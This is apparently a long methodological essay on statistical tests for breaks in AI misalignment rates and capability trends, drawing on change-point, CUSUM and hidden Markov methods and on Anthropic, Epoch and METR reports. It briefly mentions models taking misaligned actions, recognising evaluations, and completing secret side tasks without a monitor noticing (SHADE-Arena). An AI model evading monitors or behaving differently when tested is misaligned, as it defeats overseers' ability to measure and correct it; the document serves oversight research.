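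Andrews (2003), a corrigendum with the same title, gives updated values. When one parameter may change, the 5% threshold is about 3.8 for a date fixed at the midpoint and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the sample. The running example's 5.92 exceeds only the first. Both thresholds assume a long series, so neither strictly applies to six observations. A cruder correction tests each of the five positions at the 1% level to keep the overall error rate below 5%. This requires a statistic of at least 6.63, so 5.92 again falls short.

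Searching across generations raises the chance of finding a spike that is only noise. If 36 misaligned actions fall at random across six equal generations, the chance that 12 or more land in generation 6 is about 1.1%, but the chance that 12 or more land in at least one generation is nearly 7%. An analyst who would have been just as interested in a spike at generation 3 should use the second figure.

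Standard tables of p-values can mislead even when the series is long. In the lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests a forecasting model of US economic growth fitted to about 50 years of quarterly data. Andrews' tables give a p-value of 0.008 for a break. A bootstrap, which simulates many data sets with no break and records how often the largest statistic is at least as big as the real one, gives 0.106. In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, Boldea and Hall (2025) recommend always using a bootstrap, even when tables are available. For the running example, an analyst could scatter 36 events over six generations many thousands of times and record the largest statistic each time.

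Most of these tests also exclude breaks close to either end of the series. In the widely used method of Bai and Perron, each segment must contain a minimum share of the observations, usually 15%, according to Boldea and Hall. With six generations, 15% is less than one, so the rule has no effect. With 20 generations it is three, so an analyst could not test for a break at the newest model until two more had arrived. The restriction exists because an estimate from one or two observations is unreliable. But developers most need to know about a break at the newest model, and Hansen makes the same point about economic forecasting.

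Andrews also devised a test for a change at the end of the sample, which Hansen describes. It compares the newest stretch of data with each earlier stretch of the same length. If each stretch is one generation, six generations provide only five comparisons. Even if nothing has changed and the generations are interchangeable, the newest will be the most extreme of the six one time in six, so even the most extreme possible result would not be unusual. That chance falls to 5% only with 20 generations.

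The end-of-sample test requires so many generations because it estimates from the data how much generations normally differ. The Poisson calculations assume that, without a break, generations differ only by chance in the trials. Under that assumption, 12 is 3.3 standard deviations above the earlier average of 4.8. If the true rates normally varied between generations with a standard deviation of 2 per 1,000 (the τ of the earlier variance formula), it would be only 2.4 above. A Poisson change-point model has no term for this ordinary variation, so the variation will tend to show up as breaks.

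### Segmented regression and BIC

A rate can also follow a trend whose slope changes. Segmented regression fits a separate line to each segment of such a trend. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe the standard procedure, which tries every permitted set of break dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The analyst can let every coefficient change or hold some constant. Holding some constant gives more precise estimates when the restriction is correct.

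Six generations are too few to fit separate lines before and after a break. A line needs two points, so the model cannot fit one to generation 6 alone. If the analyst allows one break and requires at least two generations on each side, the best fit puts the break after generation 4. The second line passes exactly through the counts of 4 and 12, rising by 8 per generation, and would predict 20 misaligned actions at generation 7. The squared error is 1.8, compared with 29.5 for a single line, partly because a line can always fit two points exactly. A jump in level at generation 6 has a squared error of 2.8 with two fewer coefficients, and implies a rate of 12 at generation 7.

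Casini and Perron note that as a series grows, analysts can estimate more and more accurately what fraction of the way through it a break lies, but the exact observation remains uncertain. An error of one or two observations is usually harmless in quarterly economic data, but in a series of model releases it could lead analysts to attribute the break to the wrong model. The uncertainty can be large. In Hansen's growth data, the estimated break is in late 1980, and one standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. A second method, designed to be reliable for small breaks, gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which does not include the estimate.

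Analysts often choose the number of breaks by picking the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is −2 times the maximum log-likelihood, plus a penalty equal to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. In the running example, a break at generation 6 lowers the first term by 5.92, so the model with the break has the lower BIC if its extra penalty is smaller than that. The penalty depends on decisions that would hardly matter in a long series. The last column converts the difference in BIC into an approximate Bayes factor.

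| What the penalty counts | Penalty | BIC selects | Implied Bayes factor for a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra rate, sample size 6 | 1.8 | Break | 7.9 |
| One extra rate and the position, sample size 6 | 3.6 | Break | 3.2 |
| The same, with a triple penalty for the position | 7.2 | No break | 0.5 |
| One extra rate, sample size 6,000 | 8.7 | No break | 0.25 |

The triple penalty comes from later research, reviewed by Boldea and Hall, which found that a model should be penalized more for each break date than for each ordinary coefficient. The sample size in the example is ambiguous because it could be either the 6 generations or the 6,000 trials.

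The exact Bayes factors were 3.9 for a position fixed in advance and 1.2 for an unknown one. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood well only for large samples. Rigaill and colleagues point out that its derivation requires a likelihood that varies smoothly with every parameter, but a change point moves in whole steps, so the usual justification fails however long the series is. They also note that BIC tends to find too many segments. There is no reason to use BIC with six Poisson counts, because the exact calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic.

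Casini and Perron point out that tests for a single break also have trouble with two breaks that cancel out, leaving the last segment with the same parameters as the first. This problem applies directly to AI models, since a temporary switch has this pattern. Casini and Perron recommend first using a test that allows for several breaks, and only then estimating how many there were.

### Cumulative sums

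In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method for detecting a change as data arrive. The analyst chooses a normal rate and an alarming rate. For each new count, the analyst divides its probability under the alarming rate by its probability under the normal rate and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, so that a long good record does not delay detection of a later deterioration. When the total reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

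Suppose the normal rate is 5 per 1,000 and the alarming rate is 10. A count of x then adds x ln 2 − 5 to the total, so only counts above 7.2 raise it. Adding x − 7 instead is a convenient approximation. The first five counts in the running example are all below 7, so the total stays at zero. The sixth raises it to 5.

Whether 5 is enough depends on the threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real change. Researchers measure false alarms by the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. With Poisson counts, the analyst can calculate both the average run length and the detection delay for the x − 7 rule.

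| Threshold | Generations until a false alarm, on average | Generations to detect a doubling, on average | Alarm at generation 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 95 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 7 | about 350 | 3.0 | No |

The delay includes the first affected generation, so 1.0 would mean immediate detection.

A developer that tracked 20 unrelated behaviours this way would get a false alarm about every five generations, even though each behaviour would produce only one in 95 generations, which is more than any developer has released. Raising the threshold to 7 would reduce the overall rate to about one every 17 generations, but the developer would detect real changes later.

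A more sophisticated detector would still face this trade-off. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, reports that Lorden showed in 1971 that Page's CUSUM method has close to the smallest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes later results that set a lower limit on the delay of any detector with a given false-alarm rate. For CUSUM the delay is roughly ln(A)/I, where A is the average run length to a false alarm and I is the average increase in the log-likelihood ratio per generation at the new rate. Here I is 10 ln 2 − 5, or 1.93. With A equal to 95, the formula gives 2.4 generations, close to the 2.3 in the table.

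According to the formula, more trials per generation would also make changes detectable sooner, because I is proportional to the number of trials. Using 10,000 trials per generation instead of 1,000 raises I to 19.3, which is enough to detect almost any doubling at the first affected model. More trials alone would still not show whether the difference exceeds the usual scatter between generations.

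These optimality results assume the analyst knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls this assumption extremely oversimplified and develops detectors that limit false alarms without it. For AI models, analysts must estimate even the rate before the change from a few generations. In the running example, normal and alarming rates of 4 and 8 would be as defensible as 5 and 10.

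### The run-length recursion

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method that tracks the run length, the time since the last change point, by assigning a probability to every possible run length. The analyst does not need to choose an alarming rate, but supplies a prior for the rate and a break probability, then repeats the following steps for each new model.

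1. Take the probability of each run length after the previous generation.
2. Divide each one in two. With the break probability, the run ends and a new one starts; otherwise it continues.
3. Calculate how probable the new count is in each case. A continuing run predicts it from the counts in that run, and a new run predicts it from the prior alone.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, then rescale them so that they add up to 100%.
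5. Add the new count to the totals for each run.

Suppose the break probability is 10% and the analyst treats the first five generations of the running example, which have 24 misaligned actions in total, as a single run. The probability of exactly 12 misaligned actions in generation 6 is 0.0048 if that run continues and 0.0187 if a new run starts. Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.0043 and 0.0019, so the probability of a break at generation 6 is 0.0019/(0.0043 + 0.0019), or about 30%. This matches the offline result for a position fixed in advance, because the online method always tests for a break at the newest generation. The same calculation gives about 5% or 6% at each of generations 2 to 5. The full recursion, which also allows for earlier breaks, lowers the figure for generation 6 to 29%.

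Published versions of the recursion define run length differently, which can mislead anyone using ready-made code. In Adams and MacKay's version, a run length of zero means that the next observation will start a new run. If the break probability is constant, the probability of a zero run length equals that constant, whatever the data. The 30% instead uses the convention in *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (Gundersen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), where a run length of zero means that the newest observation started the run.

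The break probability has a large effect on the answer.

| Break probability set in advance | Probability that generation 6 broke |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 80% |

Data from earlier generations can hardly narrow this range. Even if the analyst knew that none of the four transitions between the first five generations was a break, the 95% upper bound on the break probability would still be about 53%. The choice of prior matters much less in long series. One of Adams and MacKay's examples uses coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962, nearly 5,800 weeks, with a break probability of 1 in 1,000 per week. A lasting change in the accident rate would affect hundreds of weeks of data, enough to outweigh a poor prior.

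A low break probability also makes the method slow to react. With a break probability of 10%, generation 6 would have needed at least 14 misaligned actions for a break to become more likely than not. If its true rate had doubled to 10 per 1,000, it would have produced that many only about 14% of the time. Even if the rate had tripled to 15, the count would have fallen short of 14 more than a third of the time. If the method finds that a break at generation 6 is less than 50% likely, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is no worse than its predecessors.

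### The cost of waiting for another release

A factory inspector who is unsure about one reading can take another a minute later, but the next reading in a series of model generations requires a new model, which may be months away. If the true rate of misaligned actions doubles from 5 to 10 per 1,000 tasks, a CUSUM detector with a threshold of 5 has only about a 30% chance of raising an alarm at the first affected generation. If it raises no alarm and the developer releases that model, which then carries out a million comparable tasks before its successor is ready, the model will take about 5,000 more misaligned actions than it would have at the old rate.

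Waiting for another generation may add only modest information. Suppose the analyst keeps the 10% break probability and tests generation 7 with another 1,000 trials. If generation 7 takes 11 misaligned actions, the probability that the rate changed at generation 6 rises from 30% to about 58%. If it takes 5, the probability falls to about 13%. The second result would also fit a temporary switch. Under a model that allows only lasting changes, such a switch will tend to look like chance variation.

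More trials on generation 6, and on any earlier generations the developer can still run, would provide better evidence sooner. They would show whether generation 6 is really worse than its predecessors, which is enough to decide whether to release it. The analyst needs later generations only to learn whether the change will last.

A developer might set a low threshold and treat an alarm as a reason for more testing, without presuming that the model is unsafe. A false alarm then uses some computing time, while a missed change could affect every user of the model. If an alarm automatically blocked a release, false alarms would be far more disruptive, and the developer would have reason to raise the threshold.

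### Forecasting the next break

These methods all look for breaks that have already happened. An analyst who concludes that a break occurred at generation 6 has learned something about that generation's rate, but much less about whether another break will occur at generation 7. If the break probability is a constant 10% per generation, the chance of a break at generation 7 is 10% whether the first six counts were flat or erratic.

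The analyst can instead learn the break probability from the data, an extension that Gundersen and colleagues mention. With so few generations, the result still depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the analyst starts with an average break probability of 10%, held with as much confidence as if it came from ten earlier transitions (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9). The running example adds five transitions. The estimate would fall to about 7% if the analyst knew that none of them was a break, and rise to about 13% if exactly one was. Settling whether generation 6 broke would therefore change the forecast for the next break by less than seven percentage points.

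## Published tests for breaks in AI capability trends

The published work closest to a break test on misalignment rates is on capability trends. Several analysts have tested whether AI models started to improve faster at some point, mostly with versions of the segmented regression described above. A break in capabilities is only indirect evidence about misalignment, because it can raise the possible harm (h) and the failure rate of safeguards (u) without changing whether the model is misaligned (p).

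### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight growth curves on four measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The other two are an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

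Models are often tested on different questions, so an index has to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions it was given. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). This is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and higher discrimination makes it change more steeply around that point. The analyst chooses the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the recorded answers.

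Three of the eight curves are made of straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer) and one for all other models. The other five curve upwards, some much faster than others. The most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better, so Epoch AI ranked the curves by how accurately they forecast later data. It fitted each curve to at least the first four or five data points, predicted the rest, then added one observation and repeated. It had decided in advance to focus on the errors within six months of each cutoff.

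Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index has accelerated since 2023. A model with two linear trends gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it. Each forecast used only earlier data, but Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. The earliest windows, which ended in January 2024 for METR's data and June 2024 for the ECI, contained no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The "reasoning model" label doesn't identify a cause either, because developers began using more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.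 Several of the accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. This may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Another reason may be that the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a moderate change in slope could easily go undetected. If models arrive at a steady pace, the standard error of a slope is proportional to the length of the period raised to the power −1.5, so one year of data gives an error about 2.8 times as large as two years would.

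Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four ways of selecting models, such as using only record-setting releases or only the main numbered releases of three large developers. One version filled in values for every day between releases, because otherwise a developer that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster. The main conclusions held in all four versions, so they probably do not depend on how the models were selected.

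Forecast validation can't test for a break at the newest AI model. In the running example, a constant rate fitted to the first five generations predicts 4.8 misaligned actions at generation 6, and a straight line predicts 4.5. Both miss the observed 12 by more than 7. A statistical model with a break at generation 6 might do better, but nobody can test its forecasts until generation 7 exists.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

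Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced a simpler measure of whether capabilities had accelerated. If they had not accelerated at all, the company could rule out that AI was helping to double the pace of its own progress.

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It keeps the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops any model that does not raise the company's record. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits a straight line on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means the slope did not change.

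Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, the last model before Mythos Preview.

The choice of breakpoint matters this much because one high score has more effect on a short line than on a long one. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend rising by 13.6 points a year. A line that leaves the old trend two months before the new model must gain those 5.8 points in a sixth of a year, so it rises by 48 points a year, 3.6 times the old rate. A line that leaves the trend a year before the model rises by only 19 points a year, 1.4 times the old rate. Reporting the whole range, as Anthropic did, is much better than picking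 one breakpoint, but the range reflects only the choice of date, not the uncertainty in the scores.

Anthropic also recalculated the ratio without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found it relatively stable. In a walk-forward analysis, it refitted the whole index at each past release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This is a good check for false alarms, but Anthropic did not report how many earlier models would have looked like breaks. Anthropic considers the selection of benchmarks the largest uncertainty, since another reasonable set could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely.

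The error bars probably understate this uncertainty. They come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% subset of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so the refits vary less than refits on entirely new benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread would be about half as large as it should be. In a later refit by Anthropic, the interval for Mythos Preview extended 2.7 points below its score. Doubling that to 5.4 points would cover nearly the whole distance to the old line. This correction is rough, because an index is not a simple average and errors in the benchmarks affect several models at once, but it makes the departure look less certain.

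Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upwards and gave four reasons for not attributing the bend to AI-driven research. Staff who had worked on the advances said they made them without significant help from AI. This is the most direct evidence, though the company concedes it is the hardest to substantiate publicly. The measure is also backward-looking, because any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend would reveal little about the new model's own contribution.

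The third reason is that productivity gains do not speed up research by the same factor, because research also depends on computing power. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Finally, when the company followed up on early reports that the model had independently made major research contributions, the claims proved weaker than they first appeared.

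A break test can show that a slope changed but not why, so Anthropic needed interviews, surveys and case reviews to argue about the cause.

### Whether the bend lasted

Later system cards show what happened to the trend over the next three months. The table gives each model's position relative to the line Anthropic fitted to its models before Mythos Preview.

| Model | AECI | Position relative to the old line | Included in the slope ratio? |
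|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 158.9 | 5.8 above | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 (April) | 154.1 | 1.0 above, within the error | No |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | On the line | No |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | Above | No |

The scores are only roughly comparable. Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scores from 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and it refits the whole index with each release, which slightly changes older scores.

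Mythos 5 was the first real test of whether the faster growth would continue. Anthropic reasoned that if Mythos Preview had begun a period of compounding gains, its successor would have moved further from the old trend line. Instead, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, close to the 2.3 points expected from two months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. At the two post-break rates, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, it would have scored about 164 and 170. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so the result is strong evidence against the steeper slope but is compatible with the gentler one.

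The best description is therefore a jump in level followed by growth at about the old rate. A slope ratio cannot represent the jump because it only compares two slopes. The jump also explains an apparent contradiction in the June document, where Anthropic places Mythos 5 above the historical trend line in one passage and concludes in another that the model remains on the established trend. Both can be right if "trend" means the old line in the first passage and the old slope, starting from a higher level, in the second.

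Opus 5, the first Opus model above the old line, complicates this description. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" rather than interpreting it as a further change of slope. Opus 5's score was nominally the highest the company had measured, but Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio as a non-frontier model because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. That is reasonable, but the intervals for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview also overlap heavily, and Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as an advance. The rule about which models count leaves room for judgment, and with so few models after the break, including one model can change the ratio considerably.

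Selecting only frontier models also means that the series can never fall. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview and scored close to the old line, but they could not lower the ratio because they set no record. This selection is defensible for measuring what the best model can do, but it would be a serious mistake with misalignment rates, where an analyst needs to see deterioration. In the running example, if an analyst kept only the generations that set a new record for good behaviour, only generation 1 would remain, and the 12 misaligned actions at generation 6 would disappear from the data.

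The dispute over the cause continued after the bend seemed to level off. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of internal research as in line with current trends. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. He rejects the company's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 remains below its threshold. METR's estimate refers to a later internal model, so it does not show that Anthropic misread the bend in April, but it suggests that AI could nearly double the pace of research without a clear break in the capability trend.

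### Breakpoints in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons go back to GPT-2 in 2019, which makes them one of the longest capability series. An informal analysis on an online forum fitted a straight line, and then a line with one bend, to the logarithm of the record-setting time horizons. The line with the bend had the better BIC. The analyst then re-estimated the date of the bend several thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points.

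The median estimate was late April 2024. Half of the estimates fell between February and May 2024, and the middle 90% ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Dropping a fifth of the data can therefore move the estimated break by more than a year. As with Anthropic's error bars, the true uncertainty is probably larger, because the random subsets overlap.

The median date seems to count against reasoning models as the cause, but it may be too early. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model with built-in reasoning, in September 2024, and several models without it appear to be on the faster trend. However, a bent line has no gap at the bend, so fitting one to data that contain a jump can put the bend too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time horizon doubled twice a year until September 2024, jumped by one extra doubling, and then doubled four times a year. The new line, extended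 backwards, would meet the old one in March 2024, half a year before the jump. The estimated bend is too early by roughly the size of the jump divided by the increase in slope. Epoch AI's pair of lines avoids this problem because it allows both a jump and a new slope.

METR also changed its tests in January 2026. It expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, and moved to different testing software. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows the doubling time in days, which depends on both the starting year and the set of tasks.

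| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The revision made the recent trend steeper by lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 54 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks and about 91 times on the revised tasks, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but still considers the new suite an improvement overall.

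The doubling time for the full period hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest any model from before 2023 and reused the old results for three of them. In the combined series, the set of tasks changes at about the same time as one of the possible break dates, which would complicate a break test. An analyst could avoid this by using only models tested on the same tasks, but would then have no data from before 2023.

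In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. This was slower than the January estimate for models from 2024 onward but faster than the January estimate for models from 2023 onward. METR had also added new, harder tasks by then, so these figures alone do not show whether growth had sped up, slowed or stayed the same.

Changes in hardware can also distort a trend. One of Anthropic's evaluations measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic discovered that past runs had used different types of processor, and repeated them on a single type. The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 barely changed, but the result for Mythos Preview rose by 43%, which increased its advantage over Opus 4.6 from a factor of 1.4 to 2.0. An analyst looking for a break between those two models would have found a much smaller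 one before the correction.

### Capability breaks and misalignment

In Anthropic's own assessments, misalignment follows capability only loosely. Mythos Preview was far above the capability trend, yet Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model to date by essentially all available measures. Mythos 5 was about as far above the trend, but Anthropic judged it slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and comparable to Opus 4.8, which was on the trend. Opus 5 had the highest capability score of the three, and Anthropic found it better aligned than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on most measures.

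These assessments have the weaknesses of all such tests, including that models can recognise them. They mostly measure how often a model misbehaves, which is closer to p than to h. Anthropic warned that when Mythos Preview took a misaligned action, its capabilities could make the result very concerning. So a capability break could raise the expected harm even while the rate of misaligned actions fell.

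Even the capabilities most relevant to evading safeguards do not always rise with the general index. SHADE-Arena measures how often a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 succeeded less often than Mythos Preview, although Opus 5 has the higher AECI. An analyst who used a break in the AECI to adjust an estimate of a monitor's failure rate would have adjusted it in the wrong direction for Opus 5.

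The assessed risk can also rise without a capability break. In the September document, Anthropic reported no unusual acceleration in research, but adopted the higher misalignment rating from its August report.

The slope ratio does not transfer well to misalignment rates. It works for the AECI because the earlier slope is steady and clearly positive. In the running example, a line fitted through the first five generations falls by 0.1 misaligned actions per generation, and the count then rises by 8 from generation 5 to generation 6. The resulting ratio of −80 is not useful, and one more misaligned action at generation 5 would have made the earlier slope positive and the ratio 70. The difference between the slopes is more stable, at 8.1 in the first case and 6.9 in the second, but the later slope still depends on a single generation.

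## Hidden Markov regime models

A change-point model treats each break as a lasting move to a new rate. But a developer might train one bad generation, find the fault and return to the old rate with the next. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can represent both cases. It assigns each generation to one of a few unobserved regimes, which the analyst infers from the data.

### Regimes, transitions and counts

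To set up an HMM, the analyst chooses the number of regimes, a distribution of data for each regime, and a transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each regime to each other one. In the running example, suppose misaligned actions follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5 per 1,000 trials in a low regime and 12 in a high regime. One possible transition matrix is this:

| Current generation | Next generation low | Next generation high |
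|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The switching probability is 0.1 and the return probability is 0.5. Each row adds up to 1.

In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) set out the two usual assumptions, that the next regime depends only on the current one and that each observation depends only on the regime at that time. Both are doubtful for AI models. A developer that has already repaired one bad generation may be better at avoiding another, so earlier regimes could matter too. Successive generations also share training data, so their counts may be related even within a regime.

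James Hamilton popularized these models in economics. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, used one to infer shifts between positive and negative growth in the US economy. A later survey, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016), reports that output grew at an average annual rate of 4.5% in quarters that the official dating committee classed as expansions, and that 95% of those quarters were followed by another quarter of expansion. A simple HMM fitted to output without the committee's dates gives very similar figures. This is good evidence that the method can recover real regimes, but Hamilton's postwar data included 11 recessions, whereas the running example has at most one visible switch.

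### Hamilton's filter

Hamilton's filter updates the probability of each regime as each new observation arrives, in three steps.

1. Predict. Use the transition matrix to turn the last generation's regime probabilities into probabilities for the new generation.
2. Weight. Multiply each regime's predicted probability by the likelihood of the new count in that regime.
3. Normalise. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

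Gundersen and colleagues point out that the run-length recursion used earlier for online change-point detection is essentially the same calculation, with run lengths in place of regimes.

Suppose generation 1 was in the low regime, the switching probability is 0.1, and the high regime is permanent, so the return probability is zero.

| Generation | Count | Predicted probability of high | Likelihood if low | Likelihood if high | Updated probability of high |
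|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10.0% | 0.146 | 0.025 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 11.7% | 0.175 | 0.013 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 10.9% | 0.175 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 10.8% | 0.175 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 12 | 10.3% | 0.0034 | 0.114 | 79% |

At generation 6, multiplying the predicted probabilities by the likelihoods gives 0.0118 for the high regime and 0.0031 for the low one. Dividing by their sum gives the high regime a probability of 79%.

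The analyst also has to choose the starting probabilities. If the regimes recur, a common choice is the long-run share of time in each, which is one-sixth for the high regime under the matrix above. This choice is unreasonable if the high regime is permanent, because its long-run share is then 100%. Hamilton's survey suggests alternatives, such as using prior knowledge of the first regime, as in the table.

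### Permanent and temporary regimes

A regime that the process can never leave is called absorbing. *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) describes an HMM in which the process can only stay in its current regime or move to the next. This restriction makes the HMM equivalent to a change-point model. An analyst can therefore choose between lasting and temporary breaks by setting the probabilities in the transition matrix.

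These numbers hardly affect the result at generation 6. With a return probability of 0.5 instead of zero, the probability that generation 6 is in the high regime is still 79%. They have a much larger effect on the forecast for generation 7, and on the interpretation of generation 6 once generation 7 has been tested.

| | High regime permanent | Return probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that generation 6 is in the high regime | 79% | 79% |
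| Expected count at generation 7 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Probability that generation 6 was in the high regime, if generation 7 then has a count of 5 | 23% | 69% |

The last row uses smoothing, which revises the probabilities for earlier generations using later data. If the high regime is permanent, a good generation 7 is hard to reconcile with a real switch at generation 6, so chance better explains the count of 12. If the high regime can end, it is more likely that generation 6 was bad and generation 7 recovered. A developer deciding whether to investigate generation 6 could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same seven counts, depending on whether the model allows the high regime to end.

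Hamilton notes that Chib's version also leaves unclear how to forecast beyond the end of the data, where a new regime might begin with unknown parameters. One published remedy is to predict the size and timing of future breaks from past ones, but this requires several past breaks.

### The effect of fixing the high rate

With the same counts and the same 10% prior, the change-point calculation gave a 30% probability of a break at generation 6. The HMM gives 79% because it treats both rates as known in advance. A count of 12 is 33 times as likely at a rate of 12 as at a rate of 5, whereas the Bayes factor in the change-point calculation was 3.9.

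Most of the difference comes from fixing the high rate at 12. If the analyst instead gives it the exponential prior used for new rates in the earlier sections, the Bayes factor falls from 33 to 5.4, and the probability of a switch at generation 6 falls to 38%. If the old rate is also treated as uncertain, they fall to 3.9 and 30%.

A rate of 12 is also the most favourable choice, because no other Poisson rate makes a count of 12 more likely. Other fixed rates produce very different results.

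| Fixed high rate, per 1,000 | Likelihood of 12, relative to the low regime | Probability of having switched by generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 74% |
| 12 | 33 | 79% |
| 15 | 24 | 73% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 36% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | About 3 in a billion |

An analyst who worried about a severe regime and set its rate at 50 would conclude that generation 6, with its count of 12, was almost certainly normal. But a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5 produces 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The filter compares only the regimes on its list, and 12 is much closer to 5 than to 50. Normalising then hides how poorly both regimes fit. The analyst can catch this problem by checking the total before normalising, which is the probability that the whole HMM gave to the new count. With a high rate of 50, that total is only 0.003.

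The analyst could justify fixing the high rate at 12 if earlier evidence had established it, such as a known training fault that had repeatedly produced that rate. But if the analyst chose 12 after seeing generation 6, the calculation uses that generation's count twice, once to define the new regime and again as evidence for it.

### What a few generations leave undetermined

Estimating the rates and transition probabilities from the data would avoid these arbitrary choices, but six generations are too few. Even if the analyst knew that generations 1 to 5 were low and generation 6 was high, the data would contain five transitions starting in the low regime and none starting in the high one. In the standard Bayesian update, which Hamilton's survey describes, the analyst adds the number of observed transitions of each kind to the parameters of the prior. With no transitions to add, the probability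 of returning from the high regime to the low one keeps its prior distribution. If that prior is uniform, its 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 97.5%, so the average stay in the high regime could be anywhere from about one generation to 40.

Hamilton warns that economists face a milder form of this problem. Only observations from within a regime provide information about its parameters. Postwar data include about 50 quarters of recession, which Hamilton considers enough to estimate one or two parameters fairly well. The running example has only one generation that might be in the high regime.

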